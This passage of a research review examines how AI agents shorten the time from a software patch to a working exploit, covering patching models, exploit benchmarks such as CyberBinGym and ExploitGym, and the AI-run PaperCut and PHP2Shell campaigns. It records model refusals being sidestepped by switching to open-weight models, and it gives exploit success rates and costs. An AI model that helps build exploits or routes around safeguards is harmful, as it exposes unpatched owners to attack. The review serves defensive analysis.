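| The same, plus how fast attackers finish and leave | 6.6 |
| All of these, plus the arrival of new flaws | 34 |

Yun and colleagues find that when every rate doubles, events happen twice as fast but the danger per flaw does not change. The two papers therefore disagree about what AI accelerates, but their mathematics is compatible. The infinite average also requires a supply of attackers that never runs out. In a second model by Cosandal and colleagues, interest in a flaw fades and the average stays finite.

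Faghani's equations suggest the same conclusion as Yun's, though the paper does not test an equal speed-up directly. Repair capacity has to grow in step with discovery to keep the backlog under control. A flaw's exposure is its repair time minus the time to an exploit, so halving both would halve each flaw's exposure, while the number of flaws doubled.

None of these AI scenarios uses measured inputs. Faghani simulated a made-up network of 260 systems and describes the results as qualitative. The risk score was 0.66 with doubled repair capacity, 0.83 with segmentation (dividing a network so that an intruder cannot move around freely) and 0.62 with both, which contradicts the abstract's claim that segmentation can work better than faster repair. Cosandal and colleagues chose their rates to illustrate the transition to unlimited attacks, and their simulations confirm the algebra but don't show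 that real attackers behave this way.

Yun and colleagues fitted their basic queue model to data on 4,410 flaws that Google's automated testing service found in 260 open-source projects between 2016 and 2024. The fitted repair capacity ranged from 30 to 270 across periods, which is further evidence against treating it as constant. Repair times also had a long tail, as installation times do. However, the data cover only how long developers took to write fixes, not how long users took to install them.

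### Review and release

Before owners can install a fix, someone at the vendor must check the report, approve a patch and release it. Pesoli and colleagues argue that this work is now the bottleneck. They divide the work behind a fix into finding a suspected flaw, confirming it, proving its impact, preparing a patch, and reviewing and releasing that patch. AI has sharply reduced the effort needed for the first step, but people still do much of the rest.

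Pesoli and colleagues' best evidence is an early collaboration between Anthropic and Mozilla. Claude Opus 4.6 scanned nearly 6,000 Firefox source files in two weeks, and Anthropic submitted 112 reports. Mozilla accepted 22 of them as vulnerabilities, about one in five. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that an expert needs between half an hour and two hours to check each report, which would cost $5,600 to $56,000 in total, comparable to the $5,000 to $20,000 they assume for running the model. The estimates are illustrative because neither company published its costs. At the same acceptance rate and an hour per report, a software maker that wanted to confirm 1,000 flaws a month would need about 32 people checking reports full time.

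Some organisations have already cut back on handling reports of flaws. Atkinson notes that the open-source project cURL stopped paying for reports after low-quality and AI-assisted submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for reporting flaws, paused new submissions to a scheme that covers widely used open-source software. NIST's analysts added details to nearly 42,000 CVE records in 2025, about 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. Since April 2026, NIST has given priority to exploited flaws and critical software and has not scheduled the rest for analysis.

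Well-funded makers have coped better. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, using an automated pipeline that removed duplicate reports and fed into its existing testing and release process. Microsoft now ships about ten times as many fixes a month as it did a year ago. Pesoli and colleagues wrote in May, before Microsoft's largest releases. Their argument now applies best to the volunteers who maintain open-source projects. When a maker clears this bottleneck, the owners of machines have more fixes to install.

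Atkinson gives a more pessimistic figure from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using AI to find flaws before attackers do. In its initial report in May, Anthropic said that under 1% of the discovered flaws had a patch. Many of the findings were recent then, so the figure is low partly because makers had had little time to fix them.

### Automatic updates and deadlines

Automatic updates shorten the delay most reliably, because they don't wait for the owner to decide and they work equally well for one fix or a thousand. How much they reduce exposure depends on which machines get them. In the earlier example of 900 fast machines and 100 slow ones, an exploit on day 0 gave an average exposure of 56 days. Patching the fast machines twice as quickly lowers this to 50 days, while patching 50 of the slow machines as quickly as the fast ones lowers it to 35. But slow machines are often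 servers and controllers whose owners have good reasons not to let them restart automatically.

Governments can also set deadlines, such as the three days that CISA's June 2026 directive allows for the most dangerous flaws. The Taiwanese news report *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026) lists the other deadlines as 14 days, 60 days, or the agency's next system upgrade. The three-day limit includes weekends and applies, for example, when attackers are exploiting a flaw on a publicly reachable machine and can either automate the attack or gain full control. Agencies can also comply by switching the system off or taking it off the internet.

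*Microsoft's Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row* (Greig, 2026) reported in November that CISA had given agencies until that Friday to patch two exploited flaws in Barracuda's email security product and look for signs of a break-in. Agencies had until the end of the month to patch an exploited Outlook flaw announced the same day, probably because an attacker can use it only by persuading someone to open a file.

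A deadline changes the order in which a team installs patches, but it doesn't add staff. CISA (2026) says that agencies should defer lower-risk flaws. Suppose that 7% of the 120 weekly patches in the earlier example are urgent. A team that always handles those eight or so first can install them almost immediately. Its backlog still grows by 20 patches a week, but they are all for flaws that the team considers unimportant. Atkinson therefore recommends that every decision to defer a patch have an expiry date, and that the decision reopen automatically if someone publishes an exploit or CISA lists the flaw.

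There is no evidence yet on whether the new deadlines work. According to CyberScoop, agencies have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting them. Government bodies took an average of 116 days to patch the Cisco firewall flaw, which is a discouraging precedent, although that average includes bodies that the seven-day federal deadline did not cover.

### AI-written fixes and temporary protections

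AI can write patches as well as find flaws. Atkinson reports that in the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition, seven automated systems found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted and patched 11 of them. Patching 61% of them without human help was a considerable achievement for 2025, and models have improved since, though Atkinson presents the result as proof that repair lags behind discovery. Krebs reports that Microsoft also credits AI with helping to fix its flaws.

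Writing patches faster reduces exposure only slightly, because most of the delay comes after release. AI would help owners more by testing an update against their own software, so they don't have to wait weeks to learn whether it breaks anything. Faghani's simulation assumes that repair capacity doubles and estimates the effect.

Owners who cannot patch immediately can block attacks with network filters, which are rules that let a gateway recognise and discard traffic that tries to exploit a particular flaw. One gateway can protect many devices, including old ones that will never get a patch. *REFN* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a trained language model to write these filters. In tests on 22 families of exploits, the system took an average of 3.65 hours to produce a working filter. The paper compares this with 60 to 150 days for ordinary patching, but a filter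 leaves the flaw in place. The paper also assumes that the gateway can decrypt traffic or judge it from its unencrypted parts, and that attackers cannot compromise the gateway itself.

The share of attacks a filter stops matters more than the hours it takes to write. If machines have a mean patching delay of 30 days and an exploit exists from the start, a filter that arrives after 3.65 hours and stops 90% of attacks cuts their effective exposure from 30 days to about 3. If the same filter took two days to arrive, exposure would be just under 5 days. If it arrived in 3.65 hours but stopped only half of the attacks, exposure would be 15 days.

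Switching a system off stops attacks on it, but also stops the work it does. In November 2026, a researcher published more than 30 serious flaws in N-central, a program IT staff use to manage other companies' computers. Its maker, N-able, took all the copies it hosted offline and told customers to turn off their own servers. Greig reports that N-able saw people scanning for vulnerable systems but had no evidence of a successful attack. The shutdown may have prevented one, but it left customers without a tool they use to run their networks.

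Dick O'Brien of the security company Symantec argues that organisations should measure their time to mitigate instead of their time to patch. He says the first reported attempts to exploit PHP2Shell, a flaw in the PHP programming language, came 19 minutes after disclosure (Coker, 2026, *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era*). No organisation that tests its patches can install one that quickly. O'Brien recommends protections that owners can set up before anyone discloses a flaw, such as allowing only approved programs to run. Symantec sells such products, and O'Brien relies on the Zero Day Clock's doubtful forecast of a one-minute time to exploit, but his advice applies to any attack that begins before owners can patch.

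### The cost of patching too fast

Owners also delay because patches can break things. In *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002) modelled this as a trade-off. The chance that a new patch contains an undiscovered fault falls over time, as other people install it and report problems, while the risk of an attack on the unpatched machine rises. The best time to install is when the two risks are equal. Based on the record of faulty patches at the time, the researchers recommended waiting either 10 or 30 days.

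Faster exploits change that advice. Suppose 5% of patches are faulty, the maker withdraws half of the faulty ones within three days, a faulty patch costs the owner $100,000 and a successful attack costs $1 million. If no exploit appears until day 30, waiting until then costs nothing and gives the maker time to find nearly all the faults. If an exploit exists from day 0 and the machine has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a successful attack each day, the best delay is about three and a half days. If the daily chance is 1 in 500, the cheapest choice is to install the patch immediately.

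When exploits appear within days, the old advice to wait 10 or 30 days before patching is out of date for machines that attackers can easily reach. It may still be right for a controller on an isolated network, where an attack is unlikely and a faulty update could stop a factory.

Installing a release quickly is riskier when it contains more fixes. If each fix had a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking something an organisation depends on, a release of 100 fixes would break something about 1% of the time, and a release of 1,094 fixes about 10% of the time. Because Windows updates are cumulative, an administrator cannot leave out just the fix that causes the problem.

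A faulty update can also affect millions of machines at once. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The update contained new data for detecting attacks rather than a patch, but it reached customers automatically, as many patches do. CrowdStrike withdrew it within 80 minutes, but that did not fix the machines that had already crashed.

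Software makers can limit the damage from a faulty update by sending each update to a small share of machines first and to the rest if no problems appear, as CrowdStrike promised to do after the outage. But a staged release also lets attackers study the patch while most machines are still waiting for it. As attackers develop exploits faster, makers have less time to watch for faults.

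## Experiments in which AI turns patches into exploits

The exposure formulas take the date of the exploit as given. In 2026, several research groups tried to measure how often, how quickly and how cheaply an AI agent (a model that can run programs and act on the results) turns a patch into an exploit. The reported success rates range from 0% to 100%, partly because the models differ and partly because the groups define success differently.

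### Why a patch gives the flaw away

A patch usually changes a program at or near the flaw. Suppose a program copies a name into a space of 64 characters without checking its length, and the patch adds a check that rejects longer names. Anyone who compares the two versions can see the new check and infer that the old version mishandles such names. The same comparison works for closed-source software, because the maker has to send customers the repaired program. An attacker can also run the same input on both versions, and if it crashes only the old one, it has probably hit the flaw.

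Finding the change that fixes the flaw can still take work, because most updates contain many other changes. *CYBERBINGYM* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 updates that each repaired a known flaw, and the median update changed 1,003 lines of source code. The patch also doesn't show how an attacker could reach the faulty code from outside or gain anything by doing so.

For a long time only skilled people could do this work. The usual human baseline is RAND's 2017 estimate, mentioned earlier, of about three weeks to get from a vulnerability to an exploit. Attempts to automate the work date back to at least 2008, when David Brumley, Dawn Song and two co-authors published *Automatic patch-based exploit generation is possible*. Brumley and Song have since co-written the main AI benchmarks in this field.

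### From a crash to a dependable attack

One of these benchmarks, Brumley's ExploitBench, divides exploit writing into 16 capabilities on five tiers. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) explain that the tiers matter because a proof of concept shows only that an attacker can reach the flaw, while on the top tier the attacker can run any code in the program under attack.

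An exploit that fails half the time may be of little use. Attackers may get only one attempt, so buyers of exploits pay for reliability. The publicly known exploits for one 2023 flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, depended partly on chance. Anthropic's Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, Brumley's co-author, and the person who wrote an earlier exploit had once discussed the same plan but dismissed it as too complex.

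Real machines also have defences that make flaws harder to exploit. Some defences load a program at an unpredictable memory address, so that an attacker does not know where to find it. A sandbox confines a program so that taking it over gives access to little else. A study can therefore demonstrate a crash, a working exploit on an undefended machine, or an attack that works repeatedly on a defended one.

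### CyberBinGym: exploits from compiled updates

Most users receive updates as compiled programs, without the names and comments that make source code readable. CyberBinGym, published in November 2026, tests agents on such programs. Its 100 tasks come from real memory-handling flaws in 53 widely used open-source projects, including software for images, networking and cryptography. For each task, the agent gets the old and patched versions of the program, but no source code, description of the flaw or web search.

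Wijayadi and colleagues scored triggering the flaw and gaining control separately. The agent got credit for triggering the flaw if it supplied an input that caused the expected failure in the old version but not in the new one. It got credit for gaining control if it broke into a separate service running the old program and read a secret file that only an administrator could open. The researchers checked the records of these break-ins by hand and rejected any that had taken a shortcut.

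| Model | Triggered the flaw | Gained control | Average cost per task | Average time per task | Cost per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 88% | 20% | $28.11 | 2.1 hours | $141 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 6% | $14.90 | 1.3 hours | $248 |
| Kimi K3 | 64% | 0% | $38.34 | 5.8 hours | none |

The last column divides the cost of all 100 attempts by the number of exploits. GPT-5.6 took about 11 hours per exploit, including time spent on failed attempts, compared with the human baseline of three weeks. This comparison overstates the model's advantage, because a skilled person might also have solved many of the 80 tasks the model failed.

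Some of those 80 tasks may have been impossible. At least one of the three agents exploited 22 tasks, and GPT-5.6 exploited 20 of them. Nobody knows how many of the other 78 programs an attacker could have taken over. On the 22 tasks known to be possible, Claude Opus 5 got no further than a crash in 13 cases and Kimi K3 in 17, so a model can trigger a flaw and still lack the skill to exploit it.

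GPT-5.6 attempted 20 tasks with and without the patched program, to test how much the patch helps. With it, the agent triggered 18 flaws instead of 11 and exploited five instead of two. The exploit rate rose from 10% to 25%, but a difference of three tasks is weak evidence when results vary so much between runs. In another test, GPT-5.6 attempted 20 tasks three times each. The published averages imply that it exploited three of the tasks once, two of them twice, and none all three times. The average success rate per run was 11.7%, barely more than the 10% without the patch in the first test. If the two sets of tasks were about equally hard, much of the jump to 25% could be luck.

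The records of the 26 successful runs in the main test are better evidence that patches help the agent. In 17 of them, differences between the unpatched and patched versions led the agent to the flaw it then exploited. In seven, the patch only influenced where the agent looked next. In four of those seven, GPT-5.6 judged the patched flaw too weak to be useful and searched for another one in the same program. Unless the update also fixed that other flaw, the exploit would work on patched machines too.

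A written description of the flaw did not measurably help GPT-5.6, which exploited the flaw in 20% of 50 tasks with a description and 24% without one. A software maker that ships a patch but withholds the details therefore probably gains little time against a similar agent.

Ordinary defences helped much more. When the researchers rebuilt the 20 programs that GPT-5.6 had exploited, this time with standard hardening, the agent triggered the flaw in 15 and gained control of two. Part of the drop from 20 to two is the usual variation between runs. In the repeated test, GPT-5.6 succeeded in only 7 of 15 attempts at the five tasks it exploited at least once, so a second run without hardening might have reproduced just nine or ten of the 20 exploits. Hardening would then explain the fall from about ten to two, which is still a large effect.

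### Crashes from source-code patches

Open-source projects publish their fixes as readable code, which makes an agent's first step much easier. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 Linux kernel flaws that researchers had already proved exploitable in a Google reward programme. The system takes only a fix as input and builds the kernel as it stood just before the fix was applied. An agent running GPT-5.1 Codex Max then reads the code, writes test programs and observes the results in a virtual machine.

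In one run, the agent used 56 of the 100 flaws to crash the kernel. Attempts, including failures, cost $4.02 and took 19 minutes on average, and the slowest success took 34 minutes. Repeated runs raised the total to 64. Success rates stayed above 50% for flaws reported after the model's training data ended, so the model was probably not just reproducing published answers.

These times are far shorter than the median of 181 days that Linux fixes took to reach Pixel phones. But every success in this study is a crash, in a kernel built to report memory errors as soon as they occur. The results show that attackers can locate and reach the flaw within an hour. Attackers would still have to turn the crash into control of a phone with its defences on.

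Patches for JavaScript packages are easier to turn into exploits. *Pocevolve* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads a fix, infers the flaw, writes test attacks and revises its own instructions after each failure. The researchers tested a simple version and a full version that adds program analysis on 190 flaws with two models.

| Model and version | Success rate | Average cost per flaw | Average time per flaw |
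|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, simple | 28% | $0.03 | 6 minutes |
| GPT-4o-mini, full | 58% | $0.09 | 26 minutes |
| Qwen3.7-Plus, simple | 85% | $0.12 | 45 minutes |
| Qwen3.7-Plus, full | 79% | $0.25 | 53 minutes |

The choice of model mattered more than the system around it. With a plain request and no revision of its instructions, Qwen3.7-Plus succeeded on 78% of the flaws, compared with 19.5% for GPT-4o-mini. With Qwen3.7-Plus, the full system cost twice as much as the simple version and did slightly worse. A tool that uses no language model reportedly succeeds on 50–60% of the larger collection from which the 190 flaws come.

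How useful a success is to an attacker depends on the type of flaw. In 41 of the 190 cases, the flaw lets an attacker run commands or code, so an attacker who can trigger it needs little more work to build an exploit. In another 58, the flaw can only make a program hang. The tests also call the faulty package directly, whereas a real attacker has to find a website or application that passes outside input to it.

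Tran and colleagues also measured how much time attackers have to turn a patch into an exploit before the public hears of the flaw. Among 26,803 CVEs with a fix on GitHub, 97% had the fix in public code before the CVE record appeared, by a median of 18 days. Afonso and colleagues found a gap of only one to five days for recent JavaScript flaws, but they counted from the release of the patched version. Tran and colleagues counted from the first public change to the code, and their data cover all languages and go back to 1999. Both gaps are far longer than the 53 minutes the slowest version of their system needs.

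### ExploitGym, ExploitBench and newer models

CyberBinGym did not test the strongest models available when it came out. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as substantially worse than its Mythos 5 model at exploiting flaws, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6, in September. Two other benchmarks include scores for both companies' stronger models.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the step at which most CyberBinGym attempts failed. For each of 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, the agent receives the source code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw, and must use them to take control of the target. The agent does not see the patch by default, so ExploitGym measures exploit writing in general rather than what an attacker can learn from a patch.

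In May, with two hours per flaw and the main defences switched off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 flaws (17%) and GPT-5.5 exploited 120 (13%). GPT-5.5 cost $34.55 per attempt, or about $260 per exploit. The kernel was the hardest target. GPT-5.5 exploited 22 of the 193 kernel flaws and Mythos Preview exploited 12. When the researchers switched the defences on and re-ran the successful cases, Mythos Preview still exploited 45 flaws (5% of the whole benchmark) and GPT-5.5 exploited 21 (2%).

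Scores have more than doubled since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives these results for September:

| Model | ExploitGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | 100% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 30.4% | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 78.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 70% |

OpenAI ran its own models on ExploitGym without a time limit and says this made little difference. The lack of a limit may account for a small part of the rise since May, because Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours.

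ExploitBench comes closer to the patch-to-exploit problem, because the agent receives the patch along with a vulnerable copy of V8. It covers 41 flaws and leaves V8's sandbox switched on. The scoring software replays each exploit with memory arranged in several ways, so one that worked by luck is likely to fail. In May, Mythos Preview reached the top tier on 21 of the 41 flaws, according to Cheng and colleagues. By September, Astra had a perfect score. The top tier is roughly equivalent to taking over one browser tab, and an attacker would still need to escape the tab to control the computer.

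Astra may have seen some of the answers in training, since all 41 flaws were already public. To check, OpenAI assembled 20 severe V8 flaws from June to August 2026 and asked the models to exploit them in V8 and in official versions of Chrome. Astra succeeded 39.0% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% when allowed more steps. The drop from 100% to 39.0% can't be attributed to memorisation alone, because some of the new flaws may be impossible to use to gain control. The 39.0% score is the most relevant of these scores to recent patches, since the flaws were at most a few months old and the target was a well-defended product.

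Astra's likely score on CyberBinGym is hard to estimate from these results. On ExploitGym, Astra scored 1.4 times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol, and the same ratio would raise Sol's 20% on CyberBinGym to 28%. On the recent V8 flaws, Astra scored 3.4 times as high, which would give 68%.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the most demanding tests, in which experts set the model to work on a hardened browser and operating system without starting from patches. Astra found unknown flaws and combined them into a complete attack that took over the computer when the browser opened a single file. In a separate chain, it went from an ordinary user account to full administrator rights. A model that can find and exploit unknown flaws can presumably also exploit flaws that a patch reveals, though OpenAI does not report how many attempts the attacks took or what they cost.

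The table shows how far each study goes. A dash means that the researchers did not test that step.

| Study and model | Starting point | Triggered the flaw | Gained control, few or no defences | Gained control, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 | Source patch | 56% | – | – |
| Tran and colleagues, Qwen3.7-Plus | Source patch | 85% | some flaw types | – |
| Wijayadi and colleagues, GPT-5.6 | Compiled patch | 88% | 20% | 2 of those 20 |
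| Wang and colleagues, Mythos Preview | Triggering input | supplied | 17% | 5% |
| Cheng and colleagues, Mythos Preview | Source patch | nearly all | – | 21 of 41 (one browser tab) |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Recent V8 flaws | – | – | 39% |

The highest scores for gaining control come from models that their developers ran without the usual safeguards. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards any exploit, and in 88% of cases the filters stopped it before it took any action. The scores therefore reflect what an attacker could do with an equally capable model without safeguards.

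### When a rumour is enough

Except for OpenAI's tests on a hardened browser and operating system, these experiments start with a flaw that already has a fix. Until a fix is ready, the main protection is that the people who know about the flaw keep it secret. In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, reported that this protection was failing.

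The flaw was in cohttp, a component for building web servers, and could expose files not meant to be public. According to CIRCL's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026), the OCaml security team received a private report on 11 August. A proposed fix was posted for public discussion on 14 August, and the corrected version came out on 20 August. Anyone could therefore read the fix for six days before users had a release to install.

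Within about ten minutes of the proposal, Madhavapeddy's website was receiving requests that probed for this kind of flaw. According to software developer Willison (2026), Madhavapeddy concluded that automated systems were monitoring public code. That is plausible, but the timing does not prove it, because scanners routinely send such requests to websites everywhere.

His other finding matters more for secrecy. When he set his own agents to look for the flaw, they could locate it "just by knowing roughly what it was about" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*). He could therefore have exploited it well before the public patch. Claude Fable refused the task, so he used DeepSeek V4 Pro.

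This is one case, involving a fairly simple type of flaw and an expert who knew the software. There was also no comparison run without the hint, so the agents might have found the flaw anyway. In CyberBinGym, which offers a partial comparison, GPT-5.6 triggered the target flaw in 11 of 20 tasks when given only the old program and no patch. It was often enough to know that a particular program contained a flaw, which is about as much as a rumour conveys.

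People preparing a coordinated disclosure normally keep the details of the flaw secret, but its existence may leak through an advance notice or a chat channel. If a hint is enough, they also have to hide that the flaw exists, which gets harder with each person they tell and each day they wait. Willison understands Madhavapeddy to mean that agents this fast are incompatible with how open-source projects now handle such secrets.

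A reader's comment under Schneier's post lists some of Madhavapeddy's proposals: develop fixes in private, release them continuously, and block attacks at the network level until users have updated. Private development would have closed the six-day gap for cohttp, but only a faster release would have shortened the exposure to someone who heard about the flaw on 11 August.

Small projects may struggle to release faster. Willison quotes Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, as saying that the project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in one month of 2026. About three quarters of them contained something that needed attention. GitHub used to assign CVE numbers to his fixes in two or three days and now takes three to four weeks, so he publishes the fixes without them. Owners whose scanners look for CVE numbers may not learn of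 such a fix for weeks, while an agent that reads the code can start writing an exploit the day the fix appears.

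## From exposed machines to actual attacks

A machine can stay exposed for months without harm, because someone has to attack it, get in, and then steal, destroy or extort something. Most flaws are never used in an attack. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's data, just under 1% of catalogued flaws have a recorded attack, and the highest counts come to about 6%. Now that AI agents can turn some patches into exploits within hours, forecasts depend heavily on why attackers have left the other flaws alone.

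### Why attackers use so few flaws

Timothée Chauvin of the research institute Epoch AI says the share is low because attackers are short of time and skill. Murphy and Stone take a similar view, citing internal files of the Conti ransomware group. The group had open positions that required considerable training, so with more recruits it would probably have carried out more attacks. They also cite a 2017 finding that people who search for flaws stay at the top of their field for only about three years, which keeps the supply of experts small.

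Another possibility is that most flaws are useless to attackers. A flaw may only crash a program, require a password, or sit in software that hardly anyone runs. Rapid7's figures fit this explanation, since attackers could use most of the flaws it tracked without a password or any action by a user. Attackers also need only one way into a network, so a group with five dependable exploits may gain little from a sixth. A 2012 paper by Cormac Herley concluded that attackers choose targets where a successful exploit is likely to pay. Murphy and Stone cite it to argue that attackers lack capacity, but it is at least as good evidence that most flaws are useless to them.

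Alternatively, attackers may exploit many more flaws than anyone records. They had used the zero-days in the 2012 study for months before disclosure, and most victims have no sensors that would identify the flaw behind a break-in.

Each explanation predicts a different effect if AI makes exploits easier to write. The table uses invented numbers to show the contrast. It assumes that researchers publish 10,000 flaws, that 100 of them have a recorded attack, and that AI then cuts the effort of writing an exploit to a tenth.

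| Why only 100 flaws have a recorded attack | Flaws worth attacking | Attacked before AI | Attacked after AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers lack time and skill | 2,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Most flaws are useless | 120 | 100 | 120 |
| Most attacks go unseen | 400 | 400 | 400 |

In the last row, the recorded number could stay at 100, or it could rise without any change in the real number if AI-run attacks are easier to notice. In the lower two rows, the damage might still grow because attackers could use the same flaws sooner and against more victims, but a count of exploited flaws would not show this. The top row also assumes that attackers are limited by how many exploits they can write. If a criminal group is instead limited by how many people it has to negotiate ransoms, more exploits will not help it much.

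The evidence from 2026 does not settle the matter. VulnCheck's count of exploited flaws grew much more slowly than disclosures did, roughly as one would expect if most flaws are useless to attackers. Google's shorter list grew faster than VulnCheck's, which fits better with attackers using new capacity to target valuable products. Google's May 2026 report also describes a group called APT45, which sent an AI model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published flaws and check proofs of concept. Google thinks the resulting collection of exploits would have been impractical to manage without AI. A shortage of labour had evidently been holding the group back, though the exploits do no harm until someone uses them.

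### PaperCut: 395 organisations in two days

The best-documented AI-run campaign of 2026 hit PaperCut NG and MF, programs that schools and offices run on their own servers to manage printing. PaperCut published an advisory about the flaws on 27 August. According to GreyNoise, a company that runs decoy machines across the internet, an attacker who probably speaks Russian created an empty workspace on the afternoon of 31 August, downloaded the advisory and the software versions from before and after the patch, and had AI compare the versions and develop exploits.

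The attacker used Codex, OpenAI's program for running coding agents, but connected it to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek releases open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. The filters that stopped GPT-5.5 in the laboratory tests therefore offered no protection against this attack.

Just under four hours after the workspace was set up, the attacker broke into a real server in Australia. A little over two hours later, the attacker controlled that victim's domain, meaning the accounts and computers on its Windows network. The main campaign began the next morning with hundreds of agents, which entered 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the afternoon of 2 September, the attacker had broken into at least 440 servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries.

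Getting in was much more common than taking over a whole network:

| What the attacker achieved | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into the server | 440 | 100% |
| Collected login credentials | 280 | 64% |
| Took secrets from the operating system or domain | 147 | 33% |
| Controlled the whole domain | 12 | 3% |

GreyNoise found that the attacker had not followed up on every break-in, so the 3% does not mean that the other victims had good defences. AI had made breaking in so easy that the attacker had access to more systems than they used. Where the attacker did gain control of a domain, it took between 5 and 144 minutes. GreyNoise could not tell whether the aim was to sell access to other criminals, steal data or demand ransoms, so the eventual harm is unknown.

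Faster patching would have prevented almost all of these break-ins. The first came four days after the advisory, and the mass attack started on the fifth day. An owner who patched within three days of the advisory, as a deadline like CISA's would require, would have escaped. Most owners take longer than that, judging by the Qualys data. Owners also had a weekend to contend with, because the advisory came out on Thursday, 27 August, and the first break-in was on the following Monday.

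In some of the domain takeovers, the attacker also relied on a pair of flaws with CVE numbers from 2021 that the victim had never patched. In at least one case, a filter run by Cloudflare, which screens traffic for websites, stopped the attack without any patch.

The four-day gap is also a poor guide to how much time owners will have in future. Nearly all of it passed before the attacker started work, which then took less than four hours. An attacker who had begun on the day of the advisory could have reached the first victim that evening.

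### PHP2Shell: attacked before disclosure

A large share of the world's websites run on PHP, as do the control pages of many routers, storage devices and firewalls. PHP2Shell is a pair of flaws in PHP that can let an attacker run code on a server without a password. The patches came out on 21 October 2026. On Amazon's security blog, Moses reports that the company's decoys recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before disclosure. The attempt came through a commercial service that hides its users' addresses. So the attempts that O'Brien dated to 19 minutes after disclosure were not the first.

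The details had leaked. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), which draws on a separate set of decoys, describes a suspicious request about 16 hours before the fix. Neither observation shows that the attackers used AI or that their exploits worked. Owners could not have patched during those four days because no fix was available.

After that, patching became useful very quickly. Mass activity began shortly after the release, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026), and many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. The flaws go back to version 5.4. OffSeq lists fixed releases for four recent branches of PHP and source-code fixes for three older ones, so anyone running a still older version had to upgrade first.

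The number of attempts was a poor guide to the number of victims. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 22 October that Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, while German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked yet. By 26 October, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, a research group in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses, and Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity had seen 35 successful break-ins, but only on decoys he had deliberately made easy to exploit.

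Security analyst Adrian Sanabria concluded that none of the publicly available exploits worked. Two security firms reportedly had working exploits but kept them private. Owners who needed a week to patch were lucky that these flaws were so hard to exploit reliably. Sanabria also cites research suggesting that published proofs of concept are a poor indicator of whether criminals have a working exploit.

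At least one group did. On the afternoon of 26 October SC Media UK knew of no publicly reported break-in at a real organisation, but one had been under way the day before. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports findings by the Israeli security company Dream about a suspected Chinese group that attacked one maker's firewalls. The group narrowed down its targets in stages:

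| Stage | Firewalls |
|---|---|
| Control page reachable from the internet | about 19,000 |
| Replied with their software version | about 5,000 |
| In a chosen country and running a suitable version | 240 |
| Taken over | 25 |
| Pursued further | 3 |

The attackers compromised only one in 760 of the reachable firewalls, in large part by choice. They wanted systems in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and in the end concentrated on three in a US government-affiliated network. The number of exposed machines was hundreds of times the number attacked, but the three that mattered most to the attackers were not a random sample of those exposed.

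Dream found Anthropic's Claude Code on the attackers' systems, along with an AI attack tool set up to use DeepSeek and Kimi models. The style of nearly 40 scripts also suggested that AI had helped write them. The exploit was not a copy of any public one. This is good evidence that the attackers used AI, but it does not show whether they could have done the same without it.

It is harder to say whether faster patching would have helped here than for PaperCut. A firewall's owner normally cannot install a PHP fix directly and has to wait for the firewall's maker, which Dream did not name. The maker had four days between the PHP patch and the observed attack. Owners who had taken the control page off the internet were safe with or without the patch. The attackers also used a Linux kernel flaw, public since May, to gain full control of each firewall. An earlier update for that flaw would probably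 have limited what they could do after getting in.

The case somewhat supports the idea that exploitation goes unseen, although here the public record was only days behind. The record can also overstate exploitation. SC Media UK reports that Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, withdrew a statement linking an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell.

### A zero-day written with AI, and a tool that reads patches

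In May 2026 Google reported what it believes was the first zero-day exploit that criminals developed with AI. The flaw was in a popular open-source tool for administering computers through a web page, and it let an attacker skip the second step of a two-step login. Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit, partly because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score.

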